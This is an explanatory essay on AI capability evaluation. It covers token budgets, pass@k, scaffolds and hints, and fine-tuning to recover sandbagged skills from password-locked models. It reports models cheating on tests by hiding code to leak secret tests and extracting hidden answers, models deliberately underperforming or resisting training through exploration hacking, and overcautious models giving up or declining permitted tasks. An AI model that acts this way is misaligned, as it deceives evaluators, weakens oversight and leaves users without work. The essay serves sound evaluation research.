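AISI describes the typical case this rule catches as an oversight, in which a model writes that it will call a tool and then doesn't. A higher score with the reminder might therefore come only from correcting this oversight, rather than from reducing self-doubt.

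The rule also misses a model that gives up by submitting a note saying that the bug has no fix. The run then ends, because Inspect allows one submission by default. The evaluator can catch this by requiring every submission to include a proposed fix, or by allowing more submissions. Inspect has a separate option for retrying refusals, but it applies only when a content filter has stopped the output, not when the model itself writes "I can't."

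### A larger budget

A model can fail a task because it reaches its token limit while still working. Raising the limit removes that cause of failure and greatly improves the performance of recent models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. On public software engineering tests, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Models completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

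The token budget changes estimates of a model's *time horizon* even more. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

These gains are some evidence that the models weren't giving up early. A higher limit can't help a model that gives up before using its budget. The extra successes came from runs in which the model was still making progress when a smaller budget would have cut it off. A larger limit might also make a model less inclined to wrap up early, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5's "context anxiety", but that can't explain a success that took 30 million tokens of work.

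A larger token budget doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens are most useful where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It recommends testing at several budgets and reporting the score at each, because a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

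Evaluators can also raise the reasoning effort, a setting on many models that controls how much they think before acting. This removes failures caused by hasty work. According to the International Network, more effort generally improves results, though the gain varies by field.

### Repeated attempts

The same number of tokens can go into one long attempt or several short ones. Several attempts remove bad luck, since a model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, then

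pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. C(n − c, k) counts the choices that contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all failed. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 succeed. For one attempt, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. For five, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. The evaluator calculates this for each task and averages the results.

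The rise from 20% to 78% can happen without any change in the model's self-assessment, because any model that sometimes succeeds will do better with more tries. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 76% chance of picking the right one at least once in five independent guesses.

Pass@k also cannot identify a model that often gives up. Suppose one model works hard on every attempt and succeeds in 20% of them. Another gives up in 60% of attempts and succeeds in half of the rest, which is also 20% overall. Their expected pass@k scores are identical for every k, but the second model would succeed 50% of the time if it kept working and did equally well in the attempts it now abandons. An evaluator has to read the logs to tell the two models apart.

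Repeated attempts also don't help when a model firmly but wrongly believes it can't do a task. If it declines in all 10 attempts, it has no correct answers (c = 0), so its pass@k is zero for every k up to 10.

The formula assumes independent attempts. With Inspect's option for multiple attempts, they aren't independent, because the scorer checks each submission and lets the model continue if it was wrong. This gives the model useful feedback that a person doing the same task might not get. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where a failed break-in is obvious, but not for calculating a drug dose, where a nurse has no scorer to reject wrong answers.

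### Reading the failures

METR wants evaluators to read every remaining failed run and write down what happened and why. It calls a failure *spurious* if a small fix would remove it on nearly any kind of task, *real* if it has no obvious fix, and a *tradeoff* if the fix would help on some tasks and do harm on others. The table sorts METR's own examples, some of which involve self-assessment, into these categories.

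| What the transcript contains | Category |
|---|---|
| The model denies having an ability or tool that it has | Spurious |
| The model gives up, or does an easier version of the task, with plenty of budget left | Spurious |
| The model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Spurious |
| The model drops an approach too easily instead of fixing its mistakes | Tradeoff |
| The model pursues an unpromising approach for too long | Tradeoff |
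| The model misjudges how many tokens an approach will take, sometimes too high and sometimes too low | Real |
| The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Real |

Giving up on a task is hard to distinguish from dropping an approach, and METR had not validated its categories experimentally. It does offer some practical tests for spurious failures of this kind: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot them, and the same mistake should recur, mostly in the same direction. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5's underestimates of its remaining tokens were spurious, because they were consistent.

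Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators use language models to search them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) demonstrates this with a refusal scanner built using logs of 400 task attempts from ten runs of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Searching for phrases like "I can't" takes less compute, but it would miss a model that solves an easier problem without saying so. The International Network recommends checking any scanner against human labels on a sample. Log analysis also requires complete logs, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies missing context, such as instructions, actions or outcomes, as the most common obstacle.

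After finding a spurious failure, METR allows the evaluator to fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Suppose a model fails 80 of 200 tasks. In five of the failures it denied having a working browser, and in seven it gave up early. When the evaluator corrects it and lets it continue, it completes three of the five and two of the seven. Those five successes put the elicitation gap from these failures at 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points. Counting all 12 as successes would have put the gap at 6 points and credited the model with seven tasks it still failed after correction.

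METR's more generous option makes sense for an evaluator who wants a cautious upper estimate of a dangerous skill. The evaluator can't use it to measure how much low self-assessment lowers performance, because using it means assuming the answer.

### Retesting on unseen tasks

By this stage the evaluator has adjusted the prompt and scaffold to one set of tasks, and some of the gain may apply only to them. The International Network calls reporting results on the tasks used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups:

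- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at while tuning.

These shares are a rule of thumb, and they can leave too few tasks for the final score. With 100 tasks, the final group might contain only 25. If the model passes 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 19 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a gain of five points. An evaluator with a small test would do better to tune on fewer tasks and keep more for the final score.

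METR treats a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones as a sign of overfitting, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. Its procedure still lets evaluators fix spurious failures in the final group, which may tempt them to count real failures as spurious. Rerunning only the failures can raise the model's score but not lower it. If a model passes half its attempts by luck and the evaluator wrongly labels every failure spurious, rerunning each failure once raises the expected score from 50% to 75%. Evaluators can limit this bias by deciding what counts as spurious before they open the final transcripts.

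### How much the scaffold adds

To find out which step mattered most, an evaluator would change the tools, budget and prompt one at a time, but studies often change several things together. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, automatic summaries of earlier work when the context grew too long, and up to 999 submissions per run. Every model got all three, so a gain over an ordinary test wouldn't show which one had produced it.

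Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, come closer to separating the effect of the scaffold from that of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on puzzle games that come without instructions. A score depends partly on how few actions the model needs compared with people, so it is not simply the share of games completed.

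ARC Prize used two scaffolds. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
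| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With maximum effort in both conditions, the adapter added 35.9 points. It also lowered the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000.

The table shows why it can be impossible to say how much one change adds to a score. Going from no reasoning in the Standard harness to maximum reasoning in the adapter adds 63.4 points. If the evaluator raises the reasoning effort first, effort appears to add 27.5 points and the scaffold 35.9. If the evaluator changes the scaffold first, the scaffold appears to add 61.5 points and effort only 1.9, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise.

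More reasoning effort did not always raise the score either. In the Standard harness, the model scored about half as much at low effort as it did with none. ARC Prize does not explain why. This is a guess, but the model may have written fewer notes when it could plan in hidden text, which this harness then discarded.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has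 an interest in higher scores and didn't score the two changes separately, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

Neither account attributes the gains to the model's view of its own ability. The scaffold had taken away the model's memory, and someone who saw only the slow, aimless play could easily have blamed a lack of skill or confidence. Astra scored 99.9% with its memory intact, which is the better estimate of its capability. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's models the same simple interface, which makes comparisons fairer.

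Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to errors. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

### Hints

Elicitation can also raise a score above what the model can do, most simply by giving away part of the solution. METR's guide suggests that evaluators may add facts that would help on any task, such as the date or how the tools work, but not facts that help with only one task, such as which file contains the bug. A model that fails without such a hint has a real limitation.

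Telling a model that a task is feasible can give it a hint, even when the statement is true. If the task is to find out whether a program has a security flaw, telling the model that a solution exists answers the question. An attacker examining an unfamiliar program wouldn't have that information. In such cases the evaluator should run the test with and without the statement and publish both scores. The statement reveals much less when the task already describes the bug.

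### Cheating

A model under pressure to finish may also pass a task without doing the work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

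METR tried to measure the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate on software tasks, but the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

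METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the cheated runs as successes credits the model with software skills it didn't use, and gives a figure far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Like a declined question, a cheated run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

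A model might cheat because it doubts that it can succeed honestly, in which case its low self-assessment would lower its score under METR's usual method. It might instead cheat because the shortcut takes less work, and METR's results don't distinguish these motives. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, which is a reason for caution about prompts that demand success.

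The remedy for cheating is to close the loophole and run the task again. CAISI, which found cheating in its own evaluations, now runs coding tests without internet access and gives its AI reviewers the intended solutions so they can flag runs that reached the goal some other way. It also rewrote its rules to state exactly what it would enforce, and it avoids putting hints in the same blocks of text as the rules.

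Overly strict rules can also lower scores. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, forbade models from looking up more details about the flaw. CAISI considered downloading the program's source code legitimate, as human researchers often do this, but a cautious model could have thought the rule banned it. That model might then have scored lower than an equally skilled but less cautious one. The new prompt explicitly permits downloading the code.

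## Drawing out ability with further training

With prompts, tools and larger budgets, the model still decides whether to attempt a task and when to stop. An evaluator with enough access can instead *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on a small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate finished solutions, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that succeed. Good demonstrations don't begin with claims of inability, and a declined task earns no reward, so both methods push a model towards attempting tasks regardless of what it says about its ability.

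*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists fine-tuning on the task itself as one of two common kinds of elicitation. The other is prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Prompting is more convenient because the same helpful-only model works for many tests, while each skill needs its own fine-tuning.

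### Hiding a skill behind a password

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model had a hidden skill, because the training may have taught it that skill. Researchers therefore test fine-tuning on models whose hidden ability they already know. *Password-locked models*, an earlier post from the same group, described such models as a way to check how well capability tests work on models that "aren't trying".

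In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They locked four skills this way: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the training prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one rather than just react to any extra sentence.

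The researchers fine-tuned each locked model without the password, trying to match its accuracy with the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains less information and is easier to memorise.

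The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made the locked models more accurate than Llama 7B. But the locked models often remained far below the target, no matter how many of these demonstrations the researchers used. An evaluator who has only weak demonstrations may therefore still underestimate a strong model.

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others. Demonstrations from a single branch of maths restored accuracy on the other branches, and in a model locked on both code and maths, unlocking transferred between the two. Transfer on MMLU varied by subject. Unlocking also transferred between subjects with different passwords, although those locks were weaker initially. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model may learn "give correct answers" more easily than "give correct answers in biology". If a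 habit of self-doubt is similarly general, demonstrations in one subject might reduce it in others.

### When rewards are not enough

Good demonstrations aren't always available. As Taylor and colleagues point out, nobody may be able to write example solutions for open-ended research, and demonstrations from one reasoning model may disrupt another's way of reasoning. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but someone must be able to judge the results.

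Greenblatt and colleagues tried several versions. In one, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated the process 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining errors. It did much worse on maths when the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that could solve hardly any of the problems. It failed completely when the locked model produced random text.

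The reason is that rewards can only reinforce successes that happen. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a round is

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴⁰.

At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 99.8%, and the model gets about six successes to learn from on average. At 0.01%, the chance is only 6%.

A model that always declines never succeeds, so reinforcement learning alone can't improve it, however capable it is. A model that declines 95% of the time and succeeds at half the tasks it does attempt would still have about 16 successes per round. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few demonstrations of middling quality made later reinforcement learning much more effective. If a model declines because it underestimates its ability, such demonstrations might only need to get it to try.

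A model can also resist this kind of training on purpose. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively, and reinforcement learning then failed to draw out the hidden skills.

### Fine-tuning compared with cheaper methods

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with methods that need less work. They used ordinary password-locked models and a tougher version based on *circuit breaking*, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing instead of only teaching it worse answers. The tests were programming problems and multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge.

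On the multiple-choice questions, two kinds of prompt worked fairly well. One gave a few solved examples, and the other gave the opening words of the answer for the model to continue. The circuit-broken models' ability was harder to draw out, but combining techniques still worked. Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, didn't recover the ability of either kind of model. On the programming problems, only training drew out the circuit-broken models' ability. Fine-tuning on the task worked, and so did training the models not to refuse requests.

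Supplying the opening words of a model's response could help when the model rates its own ability low, because it can't start with "I can't" if the evaluator has already written "Here is the working program". The model might still give up later in a long task.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, offer an explanation for why steering fails. In their models, the lock worked like a switch. Accuracy stayed low until the activation in one direction came close to its value in honest operation, and then it rose. A push that stopped short of this point had no effect. Their method instead sets the activation to the honest value. They measured

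share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score)/(honest score − locked score).

If a model scores 30% when locked and 70% when honest, raising its score to 68% recovers 38 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 95%. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

### One demonstration in the auditing game

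In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, evaluators had to find the sandbagging models among five. This was a harder test of fine-tuning because the evaluators didn't know which models had a lock. The two that did were Cedar, which underperformed on most tests, and Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Oak's password was the indentation of the tool descriptions. It did worse with the usual four spaces and better with two.

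In the second phase of the game, the evaluators fine-tuned models repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task from the test. This always raised Cedar's accuracy above the level it reached with its password. The evaluators ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, but a later run raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so the lock can't account for most of the gain. The demonstration may have taught the model something about hacking challenges, or drawn out ability that the original Llama model didn't normally show either.

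Further training also raised honest models' scores. One gained 10 points on GPQA's science questions, so the evaluators wrongly remained suspicious of it. The evaluators also kept whichever training checkpoint scored highest on the test, which inflated such gains.

Training the models not to refuse, which had worked in *The Elicitation Game*, failed here. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the locked models' scores didn't rise, and performance on most tests got worse. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used training examples much closer to the test. Also, Cedar and Oak gave poor answers instead of declining, so they had few refusals to remove. A model that declines because it underestimates its ability might respond better to this training.

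Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't tell whether a model is sandbagging. This recommendation also applies to models that may score low because they underestimate their own abilities. Fine-tuning can give evaluators a better estimate of capability even if they don't learn why the first score was too low.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

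The main objection to fine-tuning is that it may create the skill it is supposed to reveal. For example, one test in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always made the same moves in the same position. After training on a single winning game, most models scored close to 100% because they could replay it, so their earlier losses were not evidence of hidden skill.

Before training, a hidden skill can look the same as a missing one, and training can raise the score in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much a model has to learn from the training data to improve.

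They first explain that one example can be enough because it shows the model which kind of answer the questioner wants. Without an example, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model already has 16 equally likely ways to approach a task and an example fits only one of them, the example resolves log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty about the approach. But one example can't supply all the facts and methods of an unfamiliar subject.

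Their measure, *excess description length*, adds up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, just before training on it, than the finished model predicts new answers:

EDL = Σ (loss on each training answer before the model learns it − final model's average loss on new questions),

where loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the correct answer).

Suppose two models start by guessing at random among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question. After training, both give the correct answer a 90% probability, a loss of 0.15 bits. One model reaches this loss after a single example, so its EDL is about 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 bits. The other improves steadily over 100 examples, so its EDL is about 92 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the model with the larger EDL had much more to learn.

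EDL per example falls as researchers add data if training reveals an existing skill, but it may rise at first if training teaches a new one. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a component skill, such as multiplication, cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the answers were randomly shuffled, EDL fell almost to zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn. *Bits That Count* reports a similar difference between revealing existing skills and teaching new ones on tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

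Training only a few of a model's parameters also limits how much new knowledge it can learn. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters achieved up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

If a test accepts only answers in a certain format, one example may raise a model's score sharply just by teaching it the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, so that the evaluator doesn't count this gain as an improvement in skill. Counting it as a recovery from self-doubt would also be a mistake.

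### Control models and transfer

The evaluator can also give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. Cedar and the small Llama model it imitated would make a good pair, because they gave similar answers before training but only Cedar was more capable than its answers showed. If one demonstration raised Cedar's score by 30 points and the small model's by 10, about 20 points of Cedar's gain would probably come from hidden ability. That estimate could be too high, since a larger model may learn more from the same example.

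When training on one task improves a model's performance on others, the gain is harder to explain as teaching. After training on one science solution, Cedar's score rose by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 on tic-tac-toe, though the solution covered neither. But the small Llama model, which had no lock, also gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard after training on one programming solution. Transfer therefore suggests that the model already had the ability, but not that anything was hiding it. A lack of transfer doesn't rule out a hidden skill either. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, because it underperformed only on the hacking challenges.

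Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations can recover some of a locked model's hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from the same weak model that they had learned to imitate. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though those answers can hardly have taught the missing skill.

Changing a model's activations without training avoids the problem that training may teach the model new abilities. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared four models when prompted to answer honestly and when given an incentive to answer wrongly. They then switched off the attention heads that had lost the most connections to related heads. This recovered more of the suppressed MMLU performance than switching off random heads did, and lowered honest accuracy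 by at most 1.25 percentage points. Like the method Le and colleagues used, this one needs examples of the model performing normally, which an evaluator who only suspects that a model underestimates itself may not have.

### Whether self-doubt behaves like a lock

A password-locked model may also be a poor stand-in for a model that underestimates itself. It follows a simple rule of giving weak answers when the password is missing, which needn't involve any estimate of its ability. In ordinary training, a model might instead pick up a tendency to decline that depends on the subject, the apparent difficulty and the wording of the request.

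Locks are probably easier to undo than many natural failures, because the locked models had already learned to give strong answers to the same kinds of task. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their results are less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate sandbagging. They also trained very small models on a made-up task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

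Le and colleagues also found that a direction inside the models, fitted on school science questions, recovered hazardous knowledge too, so it didn't depend on what the model was withholding. But the direction differed according to whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance. Low self-assessment might produce yet another direction, which a method that removes a lock might miss.

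Self-doubt could also be easier to remove than a lock. Moon's overcautious model lost most of its excess caution after a simple request for short replies. If a model fails because it declines in its first sentence, one demonstration of attempting the task may be enough. If it gives up after 50 tool calls, it may need demonstrations of recovering from failed approaches, which a short, clean solution doesn't include.

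### Training only the self-assessment

Training on demonstrations can change how often a model attempts a task, how it approaches the task and what it knows. To isolate the effect of self-assessment, researchers would have to train a model only to rate its ability more highly, with no solutions in the training data, and then measure its capability.

Wu and colleagues came close to testing whether confidence makes a model persist. Their "capable" and "incapable" model versions differed in their willingness to answer factual questions but hardly in their accuracy, and the questions were too short to show any difference in persistence.

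A follow-up could train one copy of a coding agent on confident first-person statements and another on neutral ones, then give both the same long tasks and budget. Automatic tests would have to check the results, because a more confident agent might claim success more often. If the confident copy stopped later and completed more tasks, the gain would be good evidence that low self-assessment had been lowering the agent's scores. The researchers could then fine-tune both copies on a few good demonstrations to find out how much ability the confident statements had not drawn out.
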